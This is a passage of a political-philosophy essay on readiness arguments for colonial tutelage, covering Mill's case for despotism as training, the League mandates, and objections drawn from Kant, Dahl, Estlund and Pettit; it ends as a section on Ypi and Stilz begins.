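# Readiness arguments: the claim that a people is not yet fit to rule itself

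## What a readiness argument claims

A readiness argument is the claim that a people is not yet fit to rule itself, so others may rule it now and will release it when it is fit. The people has usually not agreed to this. Those who make the argument think its consent is unnecessary, often because they believe it lacks political judgement. European colonial governments defended their rule this way through much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and the founders of the League of Nations and the United Nations wrote versions of the argument into their treaties.

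*Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, as the United Nations reprints it, contains a short version of the argument. It deals with territories that the defeated states lost in the First World War. It describes the inhabitants as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", places them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", and provides that for some of them this will last "until such time as they are able to stand alone".

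Tutelage here means rule over people whom the ruler treats as learners. Its defenders say it will end when those people have learned to govern themselves. The tutor is the person, state or body that rules in the meantime. A fitness test is any stated condition that the people must meet before the tutor hands over power, such as a literacy rate or a peaceful election. The civilizing mission was the doctrine by which colonial governments justified their rule, claiming that it improved the colonized.

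Paternalism and domination are wider terms from moral and political philosophy. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. It need not teach them anything or be temporary; a seat belt law, for example, does neither, and nobody expects drivers to outgrow it. Domination means subjection to a power that can interfere at will and that one cannot check, even if the holder uses it kindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* (2006) defines colonialism as "a practice of domination", the subjugation of one people to another. If that is right, colonial rule still needs justifying even when the tutor behaves well. A readiness argument tries to justify it for a limited time.

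### The five premises

A defender of a readiness argument needs five claims to get from "this people is not yet fit to rule itself" to a right to rule them, and only one of the five is about the people's present condition.

1. Incapacity: the people lacks a capacity that self-rule needs.
2. Entitlement: this tutor is entitled to rule them meanwhile.
3. Training: the tutor's rule will supply the capacity sooner than self-rule would.
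4. Judgement: someone can judge reliably when the people has acquired it.
5. Departure: the tutor will then leave.

A defender of a readiness argument must identify something that self-rule requires and the people lacks. This might be trained officials or a habit of settling disputes in court. Poverty alone does not count as incapacity, nor does a religion or way of dressing that the people's rulers find strange. The defender must also say how much of the capacity is enough, because no existing self-governing people has all of it.

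Even if a people cannot yet govern itself, it does not follow that a particular state has the right to govern it. A man who cannot set his own broken leg may need help, but that does not settle which passer-by may hold him down and set it. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant based the choice of tutors on their "resources, their experience or their geographical position" and their willingness to serve. Those are reasons to think a state could do the job, but whether they also give it a right to do so over the inhabitants' objections is a separate moral question. The article made the inhabitants' wishes "a principal consideration" in choosing the tutor only for certain communities of the former Turkish Empire.

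The claim that tutelage trains a people for self-rule should be tested by comparing their progress with what they would have achieved by governing themselves, rather than with their earlier condition. If literacy doubles under a tutor, that shows improvement but not that tutelage was the faster route, because the same people might have opened their own schools, or learned to run a treasury by running one badly for a few years. Nobody can observe that alternative once the tutor has taken over.

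By fixing an age of majority, the law mostly avoids having to judge whether each young person is mature enough for adult rights such as voting. There is no equivalent age for a people, so someone must choose a test of fitness and decide whether the people has passed, and it matters a great deal who does this.

The promise to leave is a prediction about what the tutor will do, often decades ahead, and the officials who make it will seldom be the ones who have to keep it. In the League's text, the "until" clause applies to the former Turkish communities. For the peoples of Central Africa, the drafters listed duties and prohibitions but did not say when the administration would end, although the "not yet" of the opening paragraph applies to them too.

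An invented case shows how the premises come apart. An epidemic on an island kills every clerk who could keep the harbour accounts, and without accounts the islanders cannot collect the dues that pay for their government. A regional court, whose authority they have always accepted, puts a neighbouring state in charge over their protests. The neighbour opens a school that trains new clerks in three years, where the islanders alone would have needed ten. Outside auditors examine the graduates, and on the day they are satisfied the neighbour goes home. All five premises hold. Now change one fact at a time:

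- A dozen clerks survived, and the neighbour overlooked them because they keep their books in the island's own script. Incapacity fails, though the school and the auditors are as good as before.
- No court acted, and the neighbour simply sent a governor. The clerks are still dead and the school still works, but the neighbour has no better claim than any other state with a school. Entitlement fails.
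- The school takes fifteen years, because the neighbour's own officials do the real bookkeeping while the pupils watch. Training fails.
- The auditors mark handwriting, and keep failing clerks who could run the harbour tomorrow. The neighbour waits in good faith for a pass that does not come. Judgement fails.
- The auditors pass the clerks and the neighbour stays, having moved its navy into the harbour. Departure fails.

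These failures do different amounts of damage. If only incapacity fails, competent auditors will find the mistake at the first examination and the neighbour will leave, so the islanders are wronged for a fairly short time. If judgement or departure fails, nothing in the arrangement ends the neighbour's rule. Even conclusive proof that a people is unready today therefore shows very little about how long the tutor will stay.

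A readiness argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole set about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). In practice the premises are unlikely to be independent. A tutor that profits from its post has a reason to make the test of readiness hard and a reason to stay even if the people pass it, so the premises about judgement and departure will tend to be true or false together. This raises the joint probability somewhat, but it can never exceed the probability of the least likely premise.

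### Conquest, natural inferiority and permanent expert rule

People have justified ruling others without their consent on several grounds that involve no promise to leave. The oldest is victory in war. In *Politics*, Aristotle described a convention by which victors owned whatever they took in war, including captives, and reported that many jurists detested the idea that superior strength could make one man another's slave. A ruler who relies on conquest need not claim that the conquered lack any ability, or say when his rule will end. Many colonial governments took territory by force and only later claimed that its people were not yet ready to rule themselves. They then had to explain why they were still there, which a ruler who relies on conquest alone does not have to do.

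In his own defence of slavery, Aristotle held that "from the hour of their birth, some are marked out for subjection", and that such a person, the natural slave, can follow reasoning but has no power of reason of his own. Like people who make readiness arguments, he thought subjection was good for the ruled. But his natural slave is not learning anything or being trained for freedom, and could not win release by passing an examination. Aristotle did face a version of the judgement problem in deciding who was a natural slave, because nature often puts a free man's soul in a body fit for labour and, as he conceded, "the beauty of the soul is not seen".

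John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher who defended despotism as a form of training, was on the other side of this distinction. According to *Mill's Liberal Project and Defence of Colonialism from a Post-Colonial Perspective*, an article in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, he did not believe that colonized societies were inherently inferior. He believed that progress does not start by itself everywhere and that more advanced societies had to start it. The article still calls his views bigoted and ethnocentric, which seems fair, since someone can believe that a people can improve and still have a low and ignorant opinion of what it is like now. The distinction can also fade in practice, because a government that has answered "not yet" for a century, and has never said what would change its answer, treats its subjects much as Aristotle would have.

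Guardianship is rule by those held to know best, and tutelage is guardianship with a promised end. The political scientist Robert Dahl called permanent guardianship a perennial alternative to democracy. His guardians are an elite who know what the public good is and how to bring it about, and who also have "virtue", by which he meant the ability and the will to pursue it. According to Caleb Crain's *The Case Against Democracy*, the philosopher David Estlund coined a newer word, "epistocracy", for government by the knowledgeable, which he opposed.

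A defender of permanent expert rule argues that rulers know more than the people they rule, and expects that gap to last. A defender of tutelage expects the gap to close and commits to helping close it, so he must also show that the rulers will train the people and then leave. This commitment makes tutelage look more generous, but it also lets critics test it, because tutelage that never leads to self-rule has failed by its own standard.

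The idea of power as a trust overlaps with the readiness argument and is easily confused with it. The politician Edmund Burke gave a classic statement of the idea in *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, which supported a bill to reform the East India Company, the trading company that then governed much of India. Burke argued that all political power over other people is a trust. Its holder must use it for their benefit, answer for how he uses it, and lose it if he departs from that purpose. This argument does not depend on the ruled being immature. Burke called the Indians "a people for ages civilized and cultivated" and compared their princes with those of Germany. On Burke's account, the Company's misconduct would end its power, whereas tutelage is supposed to end through the pupil's success.

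Burke made the Company answerable to Parliament, the source of its authority, and thought only Parliament could provide a remedy. Ending the Company's power did not mean handing it to Indians. His promise to vote for giving Indians benefits to "the full extent of their capacity of receiving" faintly anticipates the later argument, but he meant legal protections against abuse. Later drafters combined the two ideas. In *Chapter XI* of the United Nations Charter, states that govern peoples who "have not yet attained a full measure of self-government" accept those peoples' well-being as "a sacred trust". They also accept a duty to develop self-government, but the chapter sets no date for completing it.

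### Chronology

- 1783: Burke tells the House of Commons that the East India Company holds its power over some thirty million people as a trust.
- 1858–1861: Mill, who spent most of his working life at the East India Company, writes a defence of its record in India (1858), *On Liberty* (1859) and *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). The Fraser Institute's *Mill's Considerations on Representative Government* sums up his position with a phrase from the scholar Alan Ryan, "self-abolishing imperialism".
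- Nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: European governments invoke the civilizing mission as they extend and defend their empires in Africa and Asia.
- 1920: The League Covenant enters into force on 10 January, a date that the US State Department gives in *The Covenant of the League of Nations*. It creates the mandate, a territory that a state administers under League supervision.
- 1945: The founders of the United Nations sign its Charter at a time when 750 million people, nearly a third of the world's population, live in dependent territories, by the count of the United Nations (2020). *Chapter XII* of the Charter provides for trust territories, the successors to the mandates, and sets their goal as "self-government or independence".
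- 1946–1947: The General Assembly forms the Trusteeship Council to supervise these territories, eventually eleven of them, in Africa and the Pacific. The Council first meets in March 1947.
- 1960: The General Assembly adopts resolution 1514, which rejects lack of preparedness as a pretext for delaying independence, by 89 votes to none with 9 abstentions. During the debate, which the United Nations summarizes in its *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, the American delegate counts 34 countries, with more than 775 million people, that have become independent since 1946.
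- 1994: Palau, the last trust territory, becomes independent in October, and the Council suspends its work on 1 November. By then every trust territory has become self-governing or independent, some of them by joining a neighbouring country, according to the United Nations' page on the *Trusteeship Council*.
- Since the 1990s: International bodies govern a few territories for limited periods after wars, outside the trusteeship system.

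## Mill's case for despotism as a form of training

When John Stuart Mill wrote about how an advanced country should govern a backward one, he was writing about his own line of work. He had only recently left the East India Company when he published *On Liberty* in 1859. According to Sánchez-Mejía (2025), in *Mill y el imperialismo liberal*, he had worked there for thirty-five years and had risen to chief examiner of its Indian correspondence, which in practice made him something like an under-secretary of state for India. His father, James Mill, had held the same post and had written a successful history of British India, in which he called the Indians barbarous or half-civilized and told his readers to judge them by their laws and institutions rather than by their art. His son did not accept everything in that book, but Sánchez-Mejía thinks it shaped much of his picture of peoples outside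 Europe.

### The exemption in *On Liberty*

*On Liberty* defends what philosophers now call the harm principle, which says that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. Mill limited the principle from the start to members of "a civilised community", as Tunick (2006) points out in *Tolerant Imperialism*. He excluded children and "backward states of society", whose people he took to be in their "nonage", the legal term for being under age.

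He then allowed despotism over "barbarians" on two conditions. The ruler must aim at their improvement, and his methods must be justified by "actually effecting that end". Chiu and Taylor's *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* stresses that Mill also set a condition for ending the despotism. Once people can improve through "free and equal discussion", it loses its justification and the harm principle applies to them in full.

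A governor can declare on the day he lands that he aims at improvement, but nobody will know for years whether his methods produce it, and he rules in the meantime. Mill did not say in this passage what should happen if the improvement never comes. His condition for ending despotism is also puzzling, because it sounds easy to meet. As Tunick notes, Indians had intellectual traditions of their own long before British rule, and people with an intellectual tradition can presumably discuss things. Mill must have meant something more demanding, which he explained two years later.

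### Three conditions and two opposite failings

No form of government suits every people, according to Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He gave three conditions that a people must meet before a given form will work for it:

1. They must be willing to accept it, or at least not so opposed that nobody can establish it.
2. They must be willing and able to do what keeps it standing.
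3. They must be willing and able to do what it requires of them, so that it can serve its purpose.

A people fails the second condition if it will not fight for a free government under attack, or hands its liberties to a great man in a moment of panic or enthusiasm. It fails the third if its members cannot leave revenge to the courts, or if they shelter criminals or sell their votes. Mill thought a civilized government would have to be "in a considerable degree despotic" to benefit people too violent to give up private vengeance.

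Mill offered no procedure for deciding whether a people meets the conditions. He wrote that no "sweeping rule" would do, and that the judge would have to rely on knowledge of the particular people and on general good sense. In the terms of the five premises, he left judgement to whoever was already judging. He also wrote that stirring up a desire for good institutions is part of preparing an unprepared people for them, which is hard to reconcile with tutelage. He asked how Italian patriots could have prepared Italians for freedom except by inciting them to demand it. Although he warned such agitators not to run too far ahead of what people could manage, an Indian who demanded self-government in 1861 was doing what Mill had praised the Italians for.

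In his fourth chapter, Mill discussed peoples who might be able to sustain representative government but would learn more under another form of government. He described two opposite failings that need different remedies.

Some peoples have plenty of courage and energy but have never learned to obey anyone. An assembly drawn from them would be just as unruly and would refuse to pass any law that restrained them. Mill thought such peoples usually learn obedience in war, because an army needs a commander with despotic authority.

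Other peoples, Mill thought, obey too readily and would elect their own oppressors if they got the vote. He argued that a single central ruler can help them if he is strong enough to take on the local ones. His main example was France from Hugh Capet to Louis XIV. The French king was at times hardly as powerful as many of his great lords, but he was the only king, so people oppressed by any lord could look to him for help. He also had reason to protect serfs and towns that wanted to escape from the lords. As he won power from the lords, ordinary people lost some of their habit of submitting. A distant king was also much easier to live under than the lord of the nearest castle.

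Both cures are despotic, but a native ruler could apply either. A people that cannot yet work a parliament might do well enough under its own king, and Mill said that monarchy suited the earliest stages of any community. To justify empire, he needed a further argument. He held that prejudice, stubborn attachment to old habits, "mere ignorance" and many other faults also make a people worse at representative government. He conceded that rule by one man or a few has no obvious tendency to cure these faults, because native rulers will usually share them. Foreigners from a more advanced society may not share them, and he wrote that their rule is often "of the greatest advantage" to a people, carrying it quickly through stages that it might otherwise never have passed.

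This at least compares foreign rule with what the people would have done without it, as the training premise requires. But Mill supported the comparison here only with a general claim about "native tendencies and chances". He also found serious political faults in Europeans without recommending foreign rule for them. He thought the French, for example, cared so much about having power over others that they had let representative government collapse, first into corruption and then into one man's rule.

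### What the foreign ruler owes

International law and custom stood in the way of conquering a people for its own good. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, an extract from his 1859 essay "A Few Words on Non-Intervention", Mill gave two reasons why the usual rules did not protect barbarians. First, the rules depend on reciprocity, and he did not believe barbarians could keep to any rule. Second, he thought that independence, which civilized nations need to develop, usually hindered the development of barbarians. He concluded that they had "no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one "at the earliest possible period". He held that the ordinary morality between individuals still applied to them.

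Under that exception, delay wrongs the people being ruled. If a people could be ready to rule itself in twenty years and its rulers take sixty, the rulers have violated the only national right Mill allowed it. But he named no court or other body where the people could complain.

The last chapter of *Considerations*, "Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State," set out the duties of rulers at more length. In it, Mill divided Britain's larger dependencies into two classes. He thought the settler colonies in America and Australia, which already ran their own internal affairs, were ripe for representative government. If they deliberately chose to separate after a full trial of union, Britain ought to let them go. India was "still at a great distance" from that state, and Mill held that for peoples like the Indians, foreign rule was as legitimate as any other kind if it did most to move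 them to a higher stage. He gave Indians no corresponding right to leave, so they would have to wait until someone decided they were ready.

In the same chapter, Mill limited the idea of despotism as training to some societies, where he thought a vigorous despotism was itself the best way to teach people what they lacked. In others, he said, the people had already learned its lessons "only too completely", so despotism itself did them no good and they could only hope for a despot who happened to govern well. Tunick reports that Mill classed Asians with peoples enslaved to despots, not with savages who had never learned to obey. If so, India would belong to the second kind of society. British despotism could not in itself train Indians, and any benefit would have to come from particular policies on land, law or schooling.

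Mill argued that good native despots are rare accidents, whereas a civilized nation ought to be able to supply one after another, backed by "irresistible force". He did not expect any nation to reach this ideal. But he held that rulers who came nowhere near it were betraying the highest moral trust a nation could have, and he called those who did not even aim at it "selfish usurpers", as criminal as any conqueror who had ruled for greed. This was harsh language from an official who had served an empire for most of his career. Yet the standard was lower than the one in *On Liberty*, which required despotism to bring about improvement. A ruler who tried for decades and achieved little would be guilty of a dereliction, but Mill applied the word "usurper" only to rulers who did not try, and he did not say that failure would cost a ruler the right to rule. Burke, who also called power over India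 a trust, had said that its holder could lose it.

Mill's best-known sentence on the subject is that "government of one people by another does not and can not exist". He meant that a whole public cannot govern another country for that country's good, because it neither knows nor cares enough about the place, though out of context the sentence reads like a rejection of empire. A public can run another country as a "human-cattle farm" for its own profit, but if it wants to benefit the people there, the most it can do is appoint some of its best men and let them govern without interference.

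Mill had plenty of evidence for this from British politics. The English public was calling for Bible lessons in India's government schools, and could not see that Hindu parents would take even voluntary lessons as a plot to convert their children. English settlers, who in his view mostly regarded Indians as "mere dirt under their feet", had friends at home and access to the newspapers. Even when the public wanted to help Indians, it heard from deposed tyrants and privileged landlords rather than the poor, who had no one to speak for them in London. Mill concluded that rulers who answer to the people they govern have the strongest reason to govern well, but that making them answer to somebody else is as likely to do harm as good.

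Mill's solution was a specialist body with long tenure, which ministers could inspect and veto but not direct. The East India Company in its final form had been such a body. Its officials went out young, chosen in the later years by competitive examination, and worked their way up from the bottom. They had no duty except to the governed and very little opportunity to profit from misgovernment. Parliament took away the Company's authority in 1858, and Mill feared that India and England would both "pay a severe penalty" for it.

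Mill knew from his own career how little a minister in London was likely to understand about India, and his account of what goes wrong is detailed and mostly persuasive. But the men he thought fittest to rule India were his former colleagues, and he had just lost a political fight to save the Company that employed them. In an 1858 petition for the Company's continued rule, which Tunick quotes, he had defended its record of leaving Indian religious practices alone unless they were "abhorrent to humanity". This doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to look for what he left out. He considered how to stop officials from robbing India and how to stop politicians from meddling in it. He counted it an advantage that the officials had made governing India the main work of their lives, but did not discuss whether such men would want that work to end. The Company also did not answer to the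 people it governed, so it failed his own test of good government. Mill admitted this, and said that in a country like India there was only "a choice of imperfections".

### The dispute over Mill's imperialism

Scholars still disagree about whether Mill's defence of empire is consistent with his liberalism. Sánchez-Mejía lists Bhikhu Parekh and Jennifer Pitts among the critics, and Tunick among those who have defended him or at least tried to understand him.

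Uday Mehta, in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), found it ironic that liberals committed to toleration and self-determination defended empire. According to Tunick, Mehta thinks Mill treated Indians as children and their experience as something provisional that British guides had to correct and complete, when Indians already had a way of life that made sense to them. Parekh accuses Mill of being willing to impose a single vision of the good life by force, and argues that demands for change must come from inside a society. Pitts, as Chiu and Taylor report her, objects that Mill avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse, and that he distinguished societies only crudely, as barbarous or civilized. Critics like these see the exclusion of colonial subjects as part of Mill's liberalism, since he promised liberty only to people at a certain stage of development and left Europeans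 to decide who had reached it.

Tunick replies that Mill's imperialism was a tolerant one. By civilizing India, Mill meant establishing the rule of law and getting people to cooperate against famine, disease and natural disasters, not turning Indians into Englishmen. Tunick relies partly on what Mill did in office. Thomas Macaulay, a member of the council that governed India, and his allies wanted to spend public education money only on English teaching. In 1836 Mill drafted a despatch defending government colleges for Indian classical languages, but the president of the board that supervised the Company overruled him. Mill also protested when the governor of Jamaica, Edward Eyre, wrongfully had people flogged and executed under martial law in 1865. The founder of the Anthropological Society of London attacked Mill in print because he would not accept that some races were unfit by inheritance.

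The two sides draw on different passages. An important one is Mill's statement in *On Liberty* that he was not aware that "any community has a right to force another to be civilized". He was discussing the Mormons, whose polygamy he disliked and whom many of his contemporaries wanted to suppress. Tunick takes the sentence to cover every community, including India. On his reading, Mill ruled out violence and forced assimilation but still allowed compulsory teaching and a government that the people had not accepted. Chiu and Taylor, who also think Mill is consistent, read the sentence more narrowly. They argue that Mormons could be improved by persuasion, so the permission for despotism never applied to them. The narrower reading fits better with what Mill wrote elsewhere in the same year, that barbarians would probably benefit if foreigners conquered them, since it is hard to see how a people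 could be conquered without force.

Tunick makes a good case that Mill did not think Indians inferior by birth and did not want to remake them in England's image. That answers part of Mehta and Parekh's criticism, but not the complaint about consent. A government can leave people's temples and languages alone and still give them no say in their taxes. Tunick grants that Mill was unwilling, for the time being, to give Indians a voice in governing themselves.

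This refusal is consistent with the harm principle, because Mill limited the principle when he stated it. It is harder to square with his view of English workers. According to Tunick, Mill had a low opinion of the workers' character but came to believe that nobody should treat them like children. He thought they should speak for their own class, and that members of Parliament could learn from hearing them. He would not yet say the same of Indians. But he thought the British understood India very badly, which was a reason to listen to Indians even if they were not ready to govern. He valued information from Indians and complained that foreign officials had trouble knowing whom to trust for it, a problem that an elected Indian spokesman, even one without power, would have helped with.

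Tunick also distinguishes the imperialism Mill defended from the kind most historians think Britain practised, in which investors and merchants sought plunder and left many Indians worse off. The Company's rice monopolies helped cause the famine of 1770, which killed a third of the population of Bengal. Mill pointed to later improvements in health care, education and public works. But he justified despotism partly by its results, so the historians' findings count against British rule by his own standard.

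### What would make the despot leave

Pitts complained that Mill offered only a crude contrast between two kinds of society, and Chiu and Taylor responded by reconstructing the stages in between. They call Mill's ideal ruler a self-extinguishing despot, because each thing he teaches his subjects makes them need him less, until they do not need him at all. Their reconstruction has roughly four steps.

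1. An absolute ruler teaches people to obey and to work steadily. Mill thought that even slavery might be justified at this very early stage.
2. The ruler stops governing by personal command and governs by general laws, so that people have to manage their own affairs within them. Mill was vague about how to do this. Chiu and Taylor fill the gap from his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which he praised small farmers who keep whatever they produce above a fixed rent. Such farmers have good reasons to plan and save, and so they learn prudence and self-control.
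3. The ruler encourages his subjects to resist local tyrants and to think of themselves as one people instead of as members of separate villages.
4. He calls their representatives together to advise him, without giving them power to overrule him. They take what they learn home with them, and in time a constitution can turn the advisers into a parliament.

This is a real theory of development, and it answers Pitts on that point. It also gives a way to measure progress under British rule in India, which was slow. In Bengal the British wanted secure and improving landowners, but they mistook the zemindars, hereditary collectors of rent for the state, for a landed gentry and made them the owners. According to Chiu and Taylor, Mill judged that the new owners "did nothing for the improvement of their estates". He blamed the inability of ordinary minds to imagine a society organized unlike their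 own. In territories they acquired later, the British gave farmers long leases but kept adjusting the rent. In 1871, eighty-eight years after Burke's speech on the Company's government of India, Mill could finally report a decision to grant permanent tenure at fixed rents, but only in the northern provinces. By his scheme, part of the country was just completing the second step.

The harder question, which Chiu and Taylor raise, is why a despot would follow the four steps if they end his own rule. The most promising answer they find in Mill is rivalry between rulers. The French king helped serfs and towns because he needed their support against his lords. Each concession served his interests at the time but later made the serfs and towns harder for any king to rule. Chiu and Taylor note that Kant had a similar theory, in which competition between states forces a monarch to educate his people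 and share power with them so that he can pay for his wars.

This mechanism works only on a ruler who needs his subjects' help, and Mill recommended foreign rule partly because foreigners would not need it. He counted it an advantage that "irresistible force" would protect foreign rulers from being overthrown. In a passage of "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" that Chiu and Taylor quote, he had written that British troops, by guaranteeing the thrones of India's own princes, freed them from the fear of rebellion or conquest, "the only checks" on an Asian despot. Many of the princes became so extortionate that they ruined their territories. Mill held England responsible for half a century of this misrule, but he did not ask what the same security might do to British rulers.

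Mill told foreign rulers that they would be usurpers if they did not aim at improvement, and Chiu and Taylor think he was relying on guilt to do what self-interest would not. They also object to his reliance on a specialist body of trained officials. Mill showed that such officials would govern India better than a distracted Parliament would, but he gave no good reason to think that their interests would match those of Indians. Examinations pick out clever men, and he seems to have assumed that clever men would also be good. Yet in *The Subjection of Women* he called the unfitness of men in general for power a commonplace too tiresome to repeat. Chiu and Taylor point out that husbands at least often love their wives, while colonial officials had no such tie to the people under them.

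Mill did expect the British to leave India eventually. Tunick finds that he looked forward to a time when Indians would run their government without English help, though he did not think it would come soon. But Mill set no date or test for it, and nobody outside the British government had the power to insist on it. His theory does suggest one way such rule could end, because people whom a ruler teaches to resist local tyrants may come to resist him too. Mill had seen something like this happen in Ireland. In a letter of 1837 he wrote that he had always been for "a good stout Despotism" there, on the Indian model, but that it could no longer be done because the spirit of democracy had already gone too far. He thought that spirit had come before the Irish were ready to do without despotism.

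## Whether greater competence gives a right to rule

In a single passage of *On Liberty*, Mill excluded from his principle of liberty both children and peoples he thought were still under age. The comparison supports two premises of the readiness argument: that a child cannot yet run its own life (incapacity), and that an adult may therefore run it for now (entitlement). Whether either premise holds for a people depends on why parents have authority over children.

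### The comparison with children

Even with children, greater competence does not settle who rules. A three-year-old needs a guardian because she does not know that a road is dangerous and cannot weigh next year against this afternoon. But that does not explain why her guardians should be her parents. The couple next door may be more patient and better educated, yet nobody thinks this entitles them to take her. Her parents have authority because of their relationship to her. They usually brought her into the world and love her, and the law holds them responsible for her. Courts remove children from parents who neglect or abuse them, but not just because somebody else could raise them better.

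A child also grows up, whether her parents teach her well or badly, but a people does not age in this way. It always contains people of all ages, and the adults in a colony are as grown up as the governor. They were raising families, trading and settling disputes before he arrived. Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, notes that many peoples had sophisticated systems of government before colonization, though these did not look like Western states. Such a people might well lack a customs service, or an army that could hold off a European one, but that is not much like being a child. It is also unclear what a fully grown people would be. *There are no adults*, a talk on Kant's view of childhood, questions his assumption that people and whole societies can leave childhood behind and become truly autonomous.

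Colonial governments often treated these adults as competent when it suited them. The political theorist Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, describes the Treaty of Waitangi, which led to Britain's annexation of New Zealand. In the English text, the Maori chiefs ceded all their powers of sovereignty to Queen Victoria. In the Maori text, they gave up only "the government over their land" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship, which was close to sovereignty. Ypi uses the treaty as an example of bad faith. It also counts against the comparison with children, because a child cannot sign away a house. A government that relies on such a treaty must think the chiefs were competent to cede their power, so it cannot easily claim that they were never fit to rule.

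Competence also varies a great deal within any people. Tutelage puts a colony's best judge under the same despotism as its least competent resident, while equally incompetent people in the ruling country keep whatever rights they have. When a court appoints a guardian for an adult with dementia, it looks at evidence about that adult, not the average competence of the town. The guardian is often a relative, whereas a colonial official might come to care about the people he governed but had a career to think about and would usually go home at the end of it.

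Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, go further and argue that this way of seeing the colonized was itself the basic wrong. Colonizers thought them incapable of managing their own affairs, like minors or mentally incompetent adults, which made them easier to exploit and humiliate. Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that colonizers did terrible things without any such belief. James I's charter for Virginia called the native inhabitants savages, but it also let the colonists mint coins to trade with them, so he evidently expected them to bargain rationally. Japan colonized Korea partly to protect its own sovereignty, and its colonial government clashed with Japanese settlers who thought it treated Koreans too much like future citizens.

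Weltman's examples are good evidence about colonialism in general, but they matter less for readiness arguments, because a government that does not call the people incapable is not making a readiness argument. Anyone who makes one must believe that a whole population of adults cannot run its political affairs, and the comparison with children gives no evidence for that.

### Kant on paternal government

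Even if a people really does lack some capacity that self-rule needs, the tutor still has to explain why he may rule it. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant considered a government that treats its subjects as a kind father treats his children. They must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and must rely on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism". He was ranking governments by the rights they leave their subjects, and under this one the subjects have no rights and receive everything as a favour, although most people would still rather live under it than under a murderous tyrant.

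Kant argued that a state may force people to leave one another free, because general laws can impose that restriction on everyone equally. It may not force them to be happy, because they disagree about what happiness is and no general law could suit them all. He thought that equality before the law was compatible with "the utmost inequality" in property and in mental powers. A brilliant subject and a stupid one may each use the courts against the other, but the first one's brilliance gives him no further power over anybody.

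A defender of tutelage could reply that the tutor aims to teach people to govern themselves, not to make them happy, and that Kant ought to have welcomed this. This answers the objection about happiness but not the one about rights, because during the lessons the pupils still have only what the tutor chooses to give them. Unless they can enforce some limit on his power, he is in the same position as the father Kant describes.

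Kant's views only partly support critics of tutelage, however. He wanted to restrict the vote to men who supported themselves by their own property or trade. The law would protect women, servants, shop assistants and barbers, but they would have no part in making it. His test of a just law was whether a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse at present, and a colonial governor might use that test to defend laws his subjects rejected. But Kant held that a people could not possibly agree to give one class a hereditary right to rule, and government by men from another country comes close to that. He also gave subjects no right to rebel, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004) points out, so people under a paternal despot could complain in print but not remove him.

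In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant discussed whether a body of clergymen could bind itself to fixed doctrines forever and so keep a permanent guardianship over the people. He said that such a contract would be void no matter who ratified it. He allowed that a people might impose a fixed order on itself for a short, specified period while awaiting a better one, as long as everyone could criticize the order in print. He was writing about religion, but the same terms would make sense for a power that rules a people it considers unready. It would need a deadline and would have to let its subjects criticize it in print. Kant also suspected guardians of causing some of the incapacity they complain about, by never letting people walk alone and then warning them how dangerous walking is.

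### Experts and bosses

Rost (2026) summarizes Dahl's more practical case against guardianship in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a study of whether a vastly more capable AI could govern legitimately. Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone can realistically have, and that no identifiable group had shown the competence required. A tutor needs these qualities for a shorter time than a permanent guardian, but he also has to understand a foreign country and be willing to give up power. Educated British officials, for example, mistook Bengal's rent collectors for a landed gentry, and their mistake lasted for generations.

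Finding a good enough group of guardians would answer most of Dahl's case. Estlund's objection would remain, because it holds even if the expert is right. In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan (Cato Unbound 2006), he called the inference from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule" the "expert/boss fallacy". The expert still has to supply a premise that links knowledge to authority. A surgeon, for example, may know much better than her patient whether he needs an operation, but she may not operate if he is conscious and refuses.

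Estlund wrote in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" is not one. He held that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is generally acceptable, though not necessarily to everyone. Caplan had suggested that economists might be given some power over policy. Estlund answered that reasonable citizens could have doubts about the economists, and that this was enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept their decisions as binding.

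Caplan was not persuaded. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he said that "because I know best", if true, seemed a far better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that general acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy. He has a point about majorities, which are often wrong, but it does little to justify rule by a foreign tutor. The people under the tutor want to know why he is deciding for them at all. Their objection does not depend on outnumbering him, since they would still have it if he brought in enough settlers to outvote them.

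A more awkward problem with Estlund's condition is that, if only reasonable doubts count, the tutor can say that an immature people's doubts about him are unreasonable. He could dismiss every objection that way, and the condition would never exclude anyone. To prevent this, the condition would have to require evidence of the people's bad judgement other than their objections to him.

Philip Pettit, a republican political philosopher, defines freedom as the absence of domination, as Rost reports. He is concerned with the power a ruler holds, whether or not the ruler uses it. If a governor could close a newspaper tomorrow for any reason he liked, editors would have to consider his mood whenever they wrote about him, even if he had not closed one in ten years. For Pettit, a state avoids dominating its citizens only when they have "equally shared control" over it.

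A tutor could try to answer this objection by giving the people a council that can veto his decrees, or courts in which they can sue him. But a people that can use such checks well already has much of the political capacity he says it lacks. If it cannot use them, they will not restrain him. An outside court might restrain him on the people's behalf, as family courts do for children, but the people would then depend on the court's goodwill as well as the tutor's.

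### Ypi and Stilz on the wrong of colonial rule

Several philosophers have asked what would be wrong with colonialism if it involved no killing, slavery or theft. The question is historically odd, but it is useful here because defenders of tutelage have in mind a tutor who does none of those things.

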